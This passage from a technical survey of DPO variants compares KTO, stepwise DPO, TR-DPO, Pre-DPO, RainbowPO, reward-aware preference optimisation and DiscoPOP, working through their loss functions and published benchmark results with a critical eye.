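A policy that meets Cal-DPO's targets can overstate how consistently people prefer the chosen answer. At a β of 0.1, the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers would be 10 apart, which the loss's own preference term would convert to a 99.995% chance that a person prefers the chosen answer. By comparison, InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

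Preference training can also make a model overconfident about facts. Suppose a model gives one of two possible answers a probability of 60%, and answers given that probability are right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer 0.2 higher than the other because it sounds better, the best policy at a β of 0.1 multiplies the answer's odds by e², or about 7.4. The model's confidence rises to 92%, but its accuracy stays at 60%. Temperature scaling, a standard fix, divides the log-odds by a number fitted on held-out questions. Dividing by about 6 would restore the 60%, but one number can't correct the confidence on every question if training has distorted some more than others.

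## KTO, stepwise DPO and Pre-DPO on the use of data (2024 to 2025)

Most of the methods described so far change how the loss treats each pair in a fixed set of preference data. Other work from the same period tried to make better use of the data. KTO (February 2024) learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. Stepwise DPO (sDPO, also 2024) trains on the pairs in order of difficulty. Pre-DPO (April 2025) trains on the same pairs twice and uses the resulting model from the first run to weight them in the second.

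### KTO's value function

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer is easier to collect than a comparison of two. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a loss for this kind of feedback from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people value uncertain gains and losses. According to the theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point z₀, respond less and less to each further gain or loss, and mind losses more than equal gains. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman fitted this formula to people's choices between gambles:

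v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 · (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses

By this formula, winning $100 has a value of 58 and losing $100 has a value of −129.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) replaces the powers with the logistic function, which is numerically more stable and also flattens out in both directions. With u for the answer's log-ratio, the value of an answer is

v = λ_D · σ( β · (u − z₀) ) if the answer is good

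v = λ_U · σ( β · (z₀ − u) ) if the answer is bad

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is whichever of the two weights applies. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Measuring it properly would require fresh samples from the policy. KTO instead estimates it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt and averaging the log-ratios. If the average is negative, KTO uses zero. Every example in the batch uses the same estimate.

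The two states from the running example show how this differs from DPO. Take β = 0.1, both weights at 1 and z₀ = 0. In state A, each answer has a loss of 0.475. In state B, the chosen answer has a loss of 0.622 and the rejected one 0.119, so the average is 0.371 and state B still has the lower loss. But in state B, KTO pushes the chosen answer up harder than it pushes the rejected one down. Its gradient weights are the same as APO-zero's, because on paired data APO-zero is KTO with equal loss weights and the reference point fixed at zero.

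Training treats KTO's reference point, z₀, as a constant, so an update on a good answer always raises that answer's probability, and z₀ affects only the size of the update. Ethayarajh and colleagues seem to credit the reference point with too much. They argue that if the model raises the probability of good answers bluntly, the KL divergence rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn exactly what makes an answer good.

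KTO's push is strongest when u equals z₀ and weakens as u moves away in either direction. Suppose the policy has made a good answer so unlikely that β · (u − z₀) is −5. KTO gives this answer a weight of 0.007, whereas DPO gives a pair with a margin of −5 a weight of 0.993. KTO's low weight is useful if the label is wrong, but if the example is merely difficult, the model learns almost nothing from it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause underfitting.

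The two weights, λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones, correct for unbalanced data. With n_D good and n_U bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D · n_D / (λ_U · n_U) between 1 and 1.5. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, λ_D should be 10 to 15 times λ_U. That range gives good answers at least as much total weight as bad ones, the reverse of loss aversion. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest that more weight on bad answers may work better.

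### KTO on reduced and unbalanced data

In the main benchmark test, the fine-tuned model behind Zephyr was trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. KTO used each pair as two examples, with the chosen answer marked good and the rejected one marked bad.

| Method | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
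| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without z₀ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on mathematics. Most of its advantage in these tests comes from the shape of its loss rather than the format of its data. The last row of the table shows this by keeping the single-answer data but giving the loss DPO's curve, which doesn't flatten on examples the policy gets badly wrong. That change removed 11 of the 13.5 points and the whole gain on BIG-Bench Hard. Discarding one answer from every pair lowered the score by only about 3 points on each test.

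However, the results were sensitive to the weights. Raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33, which is within the recommended range, cut the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 45.4.

To test unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama 7B with KTO after discarding up to 90% of the good answers, setting λ_D to 13.33 in the most extreme case. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the data. DPO was a fairly weak baseline here, since they had also found that preference training added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

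Another test used Mistral 7B and OpenAssistant, a dataset in which volunteers wrote several answers to the same prompt. Keeping only one answer per prompt cut KTO's training data by 72%. KTO trained on this smaller set won 63.1% of comparisons against the answers that would have served as fine-tuning targets, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the answers and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of nearly 4 points either way, so the test shows that KTO can do about as well as DPO on much less data, but not that it does better.

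KTO also depended less than DPO on prior supervised fine-tuning. Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with fine-tuning followed by KTO. Skipping fine-tuning before DPO led to rambling answers and whole invented conversations.

### What a single label leaves out

A single label carries less information than a comparison. When a person compares two answers to the same prompt, anything that depends only on the prompt affects both answers and cancels out, as Z(x) does in DPO's derivation. Single labels still include these effects, so the best answer the model could give to a hard question might get a thumbs-down, and a lazy answer to an easy question might get a thumbs-up. The reference point can't correct for this in practice, because the whole batch shares it.

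Converting pairs into single labels loses information too. It labels an answer that deserves 3 out of 10 as good if the other answer in the pair deserves 2, and an answer that deserves 8 as bad if the other deserves 9. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this conversion naive and used it for simplicity.

The KTO paper argues that KTO handles contradictory feedback better than DPO. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and β is 0.1. DPO's exact solution multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. If the reference model favours B by 100 to 1, the trained policy still favours B. KTO's update always raises the probability of A relative to B when desirable and undesirable examples have equal weight.

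This compares the point DPO converges to with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO's early updates also raise A's probability relative to B's. If KTO is trained to convergence with z₀ held fixed, its loss keeps falling as A becomes more likely, so A eventually gets all the probability even with only a 60% majority. Changing β doesn't alter that endpoint, which is much like the problem IPO was designed to fix. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO resolves disagreements in favour of the majority and that this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

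They advise using KTO for naturally binary or unbalanced feedback and DPO for pairs with little noise or contradiction. They consider UltraFeedback noisy, so KTO should do well on it, but results conflict. In the SimPO paper's tests, KTO's length-controlled win rate was below DPO's for both Llama-3-Base (14.2% against 18.2%) and Llama-3-Instruct (33.1% against 40.3%). Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) reuse these figures in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. KTO's best learning rate is usually two to ten times DPO's, so tuning may explain some of the disagreement. The tests also measure different things, since KTO's big gain was in mathematics and these are chat benchmarks.

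KTO's clearest use is where pairs don't exist. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

### Stepwise DPO and the order of the data

*sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) kept DPO's loss and preference pairs but split the dataset into portions. DPO trains on the first portion, and the resulting model becomes both the starting policy and the reference model for the next. Training uses each pair as often as ordinary DPO does.

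The idea came from a test in which Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO, using different reference models. The average benchmark score was 68.87 when the reference was the model itself, 70.13 when it was a model of the same size that had already had preference training, and only 67.86 when it was a much larger model with 70 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues reasoned that DPO trains the policy to separate the two answers in each pair by more than the reference does, so a reference that already separates them makes the policy separate them further.

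To order the portions, they measured how often the starting model already ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one in each source dataset, and put the dataset with the highest accuracy first. They trained a supervised fine-tuned version of SOLAR 10.7B, from the company Upstage, on about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca and then about 60,000 from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback.

| SOLAR 10.7B | Average | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
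|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 69.51 | 67.32 | 85.96 | 65.95 | 58.80 |
| DPO | 72.67 | 69.62 | 87.16 | 66.00 | 67.90 |
| sDPO, random portions | 72.56 | 69.20 | 87.27 | 65.96 | 67.81 |
| sDPO, easy to hard | 74.31 | 71.33 | 88.08 | 65.39 | 72.45 |

sDPO's average was 1.6 points above DPO's, and higher than that of Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct, a model with about 47 billion parameters. About 70% of the lead over DPO comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On these four benchmarks the model only assigns probabilities to ready-made answers. It also had to write answers on two others. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, sDPO scored 68.83 and DPO 61.02, while their MT-Bench scores were close, at 7.43 and 7.35.

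With the data divided at random, the method did no better than ordinary DPO, although it still updated the reference model halfway through. The gain therefore depended on how Kim and colleagues divided the data, and a more demanding reference model can't fully explain it. Difficulty may not explain it either, because the ordered run used only UltraFeedback in its second stage, and ending on the larger and more varied dataset could have helped for other reasons. Running the two datasets in the opposite order would have tested this, but they tried only the two arrangements in the table, on one model.

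### TR-DPO and a moving reference model

Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), the method that Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed, updates the reference model during training without reordering the data. The hard version copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps. The soft version moves the reference model's parameters part of the way towards the policy's after every step:

π_ref ← α · π + (1 − α) · π_ref

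Updating the reference model is meant to prevent the falling likelihoods that Cal-DPO also targets. As DPO's margins grow, its gradient weights shrink and the loss surface flattens, so once a policy has started lowering the probability of both answers, the gradient may be too weak to reverse this. Updating the reference model strengthens the gradient again. In state B, for example, a hard update resets the margin from 1.5 to 0, which raises the weight from 0.18 to 0.5.

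It also removes much of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. With α at 0.6, the reference model trails the policy by only about two-thirds of a training step. Margins then stay near zero and every pair keeps a weight close to 0.5, so the learning rate and the length of the run are almost the only limits on how far the policy moves. The original DPO paper found that giving every pair the same constant weight could ruin a model. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that distance from the starting model isn't harmful in itself.

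Their results with Llama 3 support this. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-Base rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. The same updates raised IPO's score from 14.4% to 29.5% and 28.1% respectively, but KTO's only from 14.2% to 14.7% and 16.5%. For Llama-3-Instruct, TR-DPO scored 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard ones, against DPO's 40.3%. The DPO figures came from the SimPO paper, which built its Instruct pairs from five answers per prompt. TR-DPO used eight, so the Instruct runs had slightly different data.

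The results were less consistent on the older Pythia models, where Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the methods directly on 500 prompts. At 2.8 billion parameters, both versions of TR-DPO beat DPO on dialogue and summaries. At 6.9 billion, the soft version lost to DPO on both tasks, and at 12 billion, both versions narrowly lost to it on summaries. All sizes used the same α and τ, which had worked well on the smallest model.

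The best evidence that TR-DPO does more than loosen the KL penalty comes from training runs at many values of β. GPT-4 rated answers from DPO and TR-DPO about equally when the trained models stayed close to the starting model. As KL divergence from the starting model grew, DPO's ratings declined first, while TR-DPO's reached a higher peak, which lowering β in ordinary DPO did not achieve.

### Pre-DPO and the weight of each pair

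Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, looked at what the reference model does inside DPO's gradient. (This is a different group from Pan, Cai and colleagues, who studied the quality of chosen answers.) Writing out the implicit rewards in the weight that the gradient gives each pair, and grouping the terms by model, gives

weight = σ( β · ( D_ref − D_π ) ), where D = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)

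D measures how strongly the model in the subscript favours the chosen answer. In ordinary DPO, D_ref and D_π start equal, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5, whether it is informative, trivial or mislabelled.

Pre-DPO changes this by using a reference model that has already learned from the data:

1. Train the fine-tuned model on the preference pairs with DPO or SimPO.
2. Freeze the result and make it the reference model, or guide.
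3. Go back to the original fine-tuned model and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the guide as the reference.

At the start of the second run, D_ref − D_π equals the separation that the first run achieved on each pair. Suppose DPO reached a margin of 1.5 on one pair and −0.5 on another, and both runs use the same β. The second run starts with weights of 0.82 and 0.38, whereas ordinary DPO, continuing from the end of the first run, would have given these pairs 0.18 and 0.62. Pre-DPO thus gives more weight to pairs that the model has shown it can learn, while DPO gives more to those it still gets wrong. Pre-DPO's weighting is sensible if many of the unlearned pairs have wrong labels.

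When the policy separates a pair of answers as well as the guide does, the weight is back at 0.5, so training continues to push the answers apart beyond that point. Under the exact solution, a second run at the same β therefore halves the effective β, as a second round of iterative DPO can.

The table shows win rates for the guide and then for Pre-DPO. Pan, Shen and colleagues trained the two Base models on UltraFeedback's existing pairs, and the two Instruct models on pairs of answers that those models had generated and a reward model had scored.

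| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), DPO guide | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO guide | Arena-Hard, DPO guide | Arena-Hard, SimPO guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 10.5% → 12.5% | 13.1% → 18.1% | 10.6% → 11.9% | 11.7% → 14.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% → 39.3% | 33.8% → 35.0% | 30.6% → 34.7% | 28.1% → 30.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Base | 24.8% → 27.4% | 34.7% → 37.2% | 33.1% → 32.6% | 38.1% → 41.6% |
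| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2% → 53.3% | 51.7% → 54.6% | 62.9% → 68.8% | 62.4% → 64.5% |

Pre-DPO improved 15 of the 16 results, by about 2.5 points on average, without making answers much longer. An individual gain of 1 or 2 points could be chance, but so many gains probably aren't.

Pre-DPO requires a second training run. To check whether extra training alone would help as much, Pan, Shen and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO for two epochs. The Llama Base model rose from 10.5% to 11.0%, compared with 12.5% for Pre-DPO, and the Instruct model fell from 36.3% to 35.2%, compared with 39.3% for Pre-DPO. A lower effective β doesn't explain the gains well either, because their search for DPO's best settings had already covered values down to 0.005. However, Pre-DPO had an additional settings search beyond the one for its guide, so the comparison equalises training time but not tuning.

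Kim and colleagues had warned against this kind of reference model. After sDPO's second stage, SOLAR's average D on UltraFeedback was 84, compared with −39 before preference training, and they took the jump as a sign of overfitting. If that model served as the guide at a β of 0.1, the average gap of 123 between the two models would give a weight of almost 1. Nearly every pair would again get the same weight, so the weights would no longer separate good pairs from bad. Pre-DPO therefore needs a guide that has been trained on the data but not overfitted to it.

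Pan, Shen and colleagues tested whether the guide should have seen the same pairs as the model it guides. They split UltraFeedback into halves and trained a guide on each, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the first half, DPO scored 11.6%, Pre-DPO with the other half's guide 12.9%, and Pre-DPO with its own guide 13.9%. On the second half, the scores were 13.9%, 13.8% and 14.1%, with no real difference between them. They conclude that guides work best on data they have already seen, but only the results from the first half give this much support.

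### Selecting prompts by preference variance

A simpler way to weight data is to leave some of it out. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts whose answers differ clearly in quality. They sample five answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and calculate

PVar(x) = Var( σ( r(x, y_i) − r(x, y_j) ) )

over all ordered pairs of answers. If a prompt has two answers whose rewards differ by 0.1, the two preference probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475, and the variance is 0.0006. If the rewards differ by 4, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, and the variance is 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" gets much the same answer every time and has a low variance. The calculation needs no preference labels, so a developer could use it to decide which prompts to send to annotators.

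The paper offers a proof that the size of DPO's gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of PVar, calculated with the policy's own implicit rewards. As stated, this can't be right for ordinary DPO. All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so PVar is zero for every prompt and the bound implies that the gradient is zero too. But every pair has a weight of 0.5 at that point, and training does move the model. The bound would make sense if the chosen and rejected answers were interchangeable draws from the policy, but then the labels would carry no information. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

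Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The high-variance half beat the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points in length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores on two sets of prompts. It also beat the half with the largest reward gaps in every test, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. They report that this lead widens when the reward model is small and less reliable, but it was largest with the middle-sized of three reward models.

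Their most striking result is that training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback's prompts produced a better model than training on the full dataset, with a length-controlled win rate of 34.3% against 32.5%. The 10% run was also about ten times shorter. Judging by the batch size and checkpoints they report, they first tested the full-data model after 2,000 steps, whereas the 10% model finished at about 310. Training on a random 10% of the prompts would have shown how much of the gain came from selection and how much from stopping early. They also describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them, so the result doesn't directly measure a saving in human work.

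### Learning from two weak answers

Preference pairs can also be selected by the quality of their answers. Filtered DPO (2024) drops pairs whose chosen answer is worse than what the policy can already write. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes nearly the opposite, that the difference between two answers can teach a model even when both are worse than the model's own answers.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning. In the official Tülu 3 preference data, the chosen answers come from strong models. In the replacement data, they came from Qwen 2.5 or Llama 3.2 models with only 3 billion parameters and were paired with worse answers. With Qwen's answers, DPO produced a model that scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official one. With Llama's answers, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by 5.5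 points, although the Llama model was worse at the subject than the model being trained. The developers of Olmo 3 later adopted the approach.

The formula that Pan, Cai and colleagues derived for the policy DPO favours suggests why this can work. That policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies, raised to the power 1/β. Suppose a mistake appears in 20% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones, while the policy being trained starts out making it only 10% of the time. Imitating the chosen answers would double the policy's error rate. DPO uses the difference between the two sets, and with β at 0.1 its exact solution divides the odds of the mistake by about 18,000. Real training will reduce the odds far less, but it should still reduce them. By the same formula, DPO doesn't correct a mistake that is equally common in both sets,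 and it increases the error rate if the mistake is more common in the chosen answers.

This is hard to reconcile with Pan, Cai and colleagues' own experiments, in which the quality of the chosen answer mattered most and widening the gap added only about a point. But some of their chosen answers were only the second-worst of five, and might have been too similar to the rejected ones for the model to learn much. The effect may also depend on the test, since their experiments measured win rates in chat, where copying a better style helps directly, whereas the Tülu comparison averaged results over many tasks.

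### Gains from the loss and gains from the data

The source of the gain is fairly clear for some of these methods. KTO's improvement in mathematics seems to come from its loss, because it disappears when a different loss is used on the same data. sDPO's improvement seems to depend on how the data is divided, since a different division removes it even when the loss stays the same. Delta learning and preference variance don't change DPO's loss, so any gain must come from the data or the length of training.

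How much a new loss helps depends on the pairs it trains on. In the Pre-DPO paper's baselines, SimPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.6 and 9.9 points for the two Base models, but lower by 2.5 and 0.5 points for the two Instruct models. Pan, Shen and colleagues suggest that length is the reason. In UltraFeedback's original pairs, the difference in length between the two answers averages 47% of the longer one. In the pairs generated by the Instruct models, it averages 30% for Llama and 22% for Qwen, so there is less for SimPO's length normalisation to correct.

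TR-DPO shows a similar pattern, with a gain of about 9 points for Llama-3-Base and about 3 for Llama-3-Instruct. The Base and Instruct settings also differ in their starting models, so the pattern may have other explanations. But if it holds, part of the benefit of a better loss comes from compensating for faults in offline pairs, and a developer who can sample and score fresh answers needs such a loss less.

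## The modifications side by side

Most of the methods covered so far change only one or two parts of DPO. The table lists the main ones by the month each first appeared, with SLiC-HF and DPO for comparison.

| Month | Method | Fault addressed | What changed | Extra requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | SLiC-HF | Cost of reinforcement learning | Loss | Target answers; usually a ranking model |
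| May 2023 | DPO | Cost and instability of reinforcement learning | Loss | Reference model |
| Sep 2023 | RSO | Training answers from other models | Data | Ranking model; 64 samples per prompt |
| Oct 2023 | IPO | Overfitting to labels treated as certain | Loss | None |
| Feb 2024 | KTO | Dependence on pairs | Loss, data | KL estimate; two weights |
| Feb 2024 | ODPO | Labels that omit the size of a preference | Loss | A score for each answer |
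| Feb 2024 | DPO-Positive | Chosen answers becoming less likely | Loss | Penalty weight |
| Mar 2024 | R-DPO | Answers growing longer | Loss | Cost per token |
| Mar 2024 | ORPO | Separate fine-tuning stage | Loss; no reference model | Weight for the preference term |
| Mar 2024 | sDPO | Undemanding reference model | Data order, reference model | A measure of difficulty |
| Apr 2024 | TR-DPO | Fixed reference model | Reference model | Update schedule |
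| May 2024 | SimPO | Length bias; loss unlike generation | Loss; no reference model | Target margin |
| Jul 2024 | β-DPO | One β for all data | β, data | Running averages; a filter |
| Dec 2024 | Cal-DPO | Chosen answers becoming less likely | Loss | None |
| Apr 2025 | Pre-DPO | Equal starting weight for every pair | Reference model | An earlier training run |

### One family of losses

Several of these losses have the same form, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. With h again for the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, the general loss is

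L_GPO = E( f( β · h ) )

Here β · h is the margin, M, and f is a convex function, one whose slope never decreases as M grows. It must also slope downwards at zero, so that training starts by widening the margin. The choice of f gives the method:

| Method | f(M) | Effect of a large margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log( 1 + e^(−M) ) | Keeps widening it, with fading force |
| SLiC | max( 0, 1 − M ) | Stops at 1 |
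| IPO | ( M − 1 )² | Pulls it back to 1 |

DPO's function equals −log σ(M). IPO's target for h is 1/β here but 1/(2β) in the original paper, so a β of 0.2 here is equivalent to a β of 0.1 in the paper.

All three functions come from binary classification, where they replace a count of errors, which gradient descent can't minimise. Tang and colleagues took further candidates from the same literature, including the exponential loss, e^(−M), and the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^M)². The Savage loss levels off at 1 for badly ranked pairs, which makes it less sensitive to wrong labels, much like KTO's loss. It also means the Savage loss isn't convex, although Tang and colleagues describe it as convex.

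When the policy is still close to the reference model, a second-order expansion separates two effects:

E( f(β · h) ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · β · E(h) + ½ · f″(0) · β² · E(h²)

Since f′(0) is negative, the term in E(h) pushes the two answers apart. The term in E(h²) grows as h moves away from zero in either direction, so it restrains the policy. For one pair, DPO's loss becomes

0.693 − (β/2) · h + (β²/8) · h²

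In state A of the running example, where β is 0.1 and h is 2, the expansion gives 0.598, which matches the exact loss to three decimal places. In state B, where h is 15, it gives 0.224, while the exact loss is 0.201. At an h of 40, it gives 0.693, the loss of a policy that has learned nothing, but the exact loss is 0.018 and keeps falling as h grows. DPO's restraint therefore weakens at large margins. The expansion is exact for IPO, because IPO's loss is quadratic. It fails for SLiC, whose loss is a straight line around zero and restrains the policy only once the margin reaches 1.

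The ratio of f″(0) to f′(0), ignoring sign, measures how strong the restraint is relative to the push. It is ½ for DPO and 1 for IPO, so DPO needs a larger β for the same restraint. Tang and colleagues found this on a summarisation task, where IPO did best with a β of about 1 and most other losses did best with a β nearer 10. With β tuned, all the losses gave similar curves of quality against KL divergence.

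The restraint differs from RLHF's KL penalty. E(h²) is calculated only on the dataset's answers, not on answers the policy generates, and it doesn't measure any drop in probability common to both answers in a pair.

### Which methods fit the form

cDPO and rDPO both fit. Since log(1 + e^M) equals log(1 + e^(−M)) + M, cDPO's loss is DPO's plus ε · M, and rDPO's is DPO's minus ε · M/(1 − 2ε). Both are convex functions of the margin. RSO, sDPO, TR-DPO and Pre-DPO also fit, because they can use DPO's loss with different data or a different reference model. β-DPO fits within each batch.

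R-DPO and ODPO come close, but they shift the margin by an amount that varies between pairs, so one function of h can't describe them. Other methods are further away:

- KTO scores answers separately, so it has no h.
- Cal-DPO's loss depends on the sum of the two log-ratios as well as their difference.
- DPO-Positive and the full SLiC-HF loss add a term for one answer's own likelihood.
- SimPO and ORPO have no reference model and average over tokens.
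- PPO and GRPO learn from rewards for newly sampled answers.

### Repairs that work against each other

The modifications conflict most clearly in their use of the reference model. SimPO and ORPO remove it, whereas Pre-DPO depends on having a better one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that the reference model stabilises training, and that a stronger one can improve DPO if β is also larger. SimPO's results show that a model trained without one can still perform well. A method can't both remove the reference model and rely on a better one, but RainbowPO shows that a compromise is possible.

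IPO and TR-DPO conflict in a less obvious way. At a β of 0.1, IPO holds h at 5 relative to the reference model. Each time TR-DPO copies the policy into the reference model, h returns to zero and IPO training raises it toward 5 again. The combination scored well on AlpacaEval 2, but it removes the fixed limit that IPO was designed to impose.

IPO responds to unreliable labels by limiting the margin between chosen and rejected answers, while rDPO pushes harder on every pair. Cal-DPO tries to make every chosen answer more likely, while APO-down makes chosen answers less likely when the model can already write better ones. These methods assume different faults in the data, so a developer needs to know which fault is present before choosing a method.

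### RainbowPO: combining the parts

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) split ten methods into seven components and tested which were worth combining. Its table isn't fully reliable for the original methods, since it lists SLiC-HF with a reference model that the original loss doesn't have. But the comparison shows some overlap between methods. For example, ORPO's preference term is approximately SimPO's without γ and with a β that depends on the rejected answer.

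RainbowPO's one new component subtracts a weighted mixture of SimPO's constant γ and the reference-model term that length-normalised DPO uses instead. In the earlier example, where the reference model's contribution was 0.2 and γ was 0.5, an equal mixture subtracts 0.35. Another component, contextual scaling, multiplies the margin by a larger factor when the reference model is more certain about its next tokens.

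The tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and pairs of its own answers. The table gives the average percentage-point change across four AlpacaEval 2 win rates, which come from two judges, each with and without the length correction.

| Component added | To DPO | To length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +1.76 | – |
| Mixed reference | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Contextual scaling | +0.16 | +0.35 |
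| Rejection sampling | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Target margin | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| IPO's squared loss | −1.71 | – |
| Fine-tuning term | – | −2.26 |

(The paper prints −1.21 for the squared loss, but its four differences average −1.71.)

The components are separate in the formula, but they affect one another in training. Mixing the reference had almost no effect on ordinary DPO but helped once the loss was length-normalised, while the same change made rejection sampling go from neutral to harmful. Zhao and colleagues couldn't explain this.

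RainbowPO keeps length normalisation, the mixed reference and contextual scaling. Together with a change to the learning-rate warm-up, these raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 51.7% with GPT-4 as the judge. Removing length normalisation from the final method lowered the win rate by 6.0 points, and removing contextual scaling lowered it by 3.1. Removing the mixed reference lowered it by only 1.1, and raised it by 0.7 when Llama 3 70B was the judge, so the evidence for that component is weak. RainbowPO also selects its components and settings using the benchmark on which it reports the results, and it tests only one model.

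### Reward-aware preference optimisation

NVIDIA's framework treats the methods as different targets for the margin. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the loss for a pair as

L_RPO = D( M ‖ T ), where T = η · ( r\*(x, y_w) − r\*(x, y_l) )

Here r\* is a separate reward model, η scales its scores, and D measures how far the margin M is from the target T. D can be the squared difference between M and T or the KL divergence between the preference probabilities σ(T) and σ(M).

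With an infinite target, σ(T) is 1 and the KL version reduces to −log σ(M), which is DPO's loss. DPO therefore treats every chosen answer as infinitely better than the rejected one, which was the IPO paper's objection. A target of 2.2 gives cDPO with an ε of 0.1, and the squared version with a target of ½ gives IPO. A target computed from the actual scores depends on how much better the chosen answer is, as ODPO's offset does.

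SimPO fits less well. Sun and colleagues include it only when γ is zero and the reference model's log-probability is proportional to the answer's length. They concede that such a model isn't a valid probability distribution. Even then the match looks wrong, because subtracting an amount proportional to length gives a penalty like R-DPO's, while SimPO divides the log-probability by length.

The framework also covers some reinforcement learning. With several freshly sampled answers per prompt, one squared version of its loss has the same gradient as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. The framework doesn't cover PPO, because PPO assigns credit to individual tokens and the framework's loss treats each answer as a whole.

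Replacing RLOO's squared distance with the KL version produced a new online method. On AlpacaEval prompts, it beat the 70-billion-parameter starting model 85.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for RLOO. Each figure comes from a single run, and the judge was the same reward model used in training. In offline training, increasing the number of answers per prompt from two to four made no significant difference.

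### DiscoPOP: losses written by a language model

If most losses differ only in f, a computer can search for a better one. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 propose functions as code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with each valid proposal, measured its MT-Bench score, and gave the score to GPT-4 before asking for the next function. After about 100 trials, they picked one that also did well on other tasks and named it DiscoPOP:

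f(M) = ( 1 − σ(M/τ) ) · log( 1 + e^(−M) ) + σ(M/τ) · e^(−M), with τ = 0.05

This loss is close to DPO's when the margin is negative and to the exponential loss when it is positive. The exponential loss is higher, so the switch creates a bump, where the loss rises from 0.847 at a margin of 0 to 0.878 near 0.07 before falling. At the start of training, the slope therefore pushes the margin the wrong way, which violates Tang and colleagues' condition on f. Lu and colleagues suggest that the bump might help by adding randomness or by changing the order in which the model learns from pairs.

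The bump may also explain why DiscoPOP fails at some values of β. The search used only a β of 0.05, at which the log-ratios must differ by 1.4 to pass the peak. At a β of 0.01 they must differ by 7, and a model meant to write positive film reviews wrote mostly negative ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that it was stuck on the wrong side of the peak. At a β of 2.5 or more, training collapsed.

DiscoPOP's gains were small. It won 13.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.2% for DPO, with standard errors of about 1 point. After the length correction, it scored 14.8%, compared with 14.7% for Hugging Face's released DPO model. On Reddit summaries, it was slightly behind DPO. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) instead tuned the parameters of a loss on simulated robotics tasks and then transferred that loss to language models.

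### Theories and classifications

In January 2026, Raheja and Pochhi proposed reducing the field to three choices: the model of preferences, the form of regularisation, and the source of the data. They describe DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO as special cases of one objective. But their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, the same three that Tang and colleagues had unified two years earlier. KTO's separate scores also don't fit their stated objective.

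They also claim that the three choices predict how training fails, which is doubtful in places. They attribute falling likelihoods to the limits of offline data, yet Razin and colleagues observed the same fall with answers the model had written itself. They blame mode collapse on too strong a KL penalty, although another of their theorems implies that the policy collapses onto one answer when there is no penalty.

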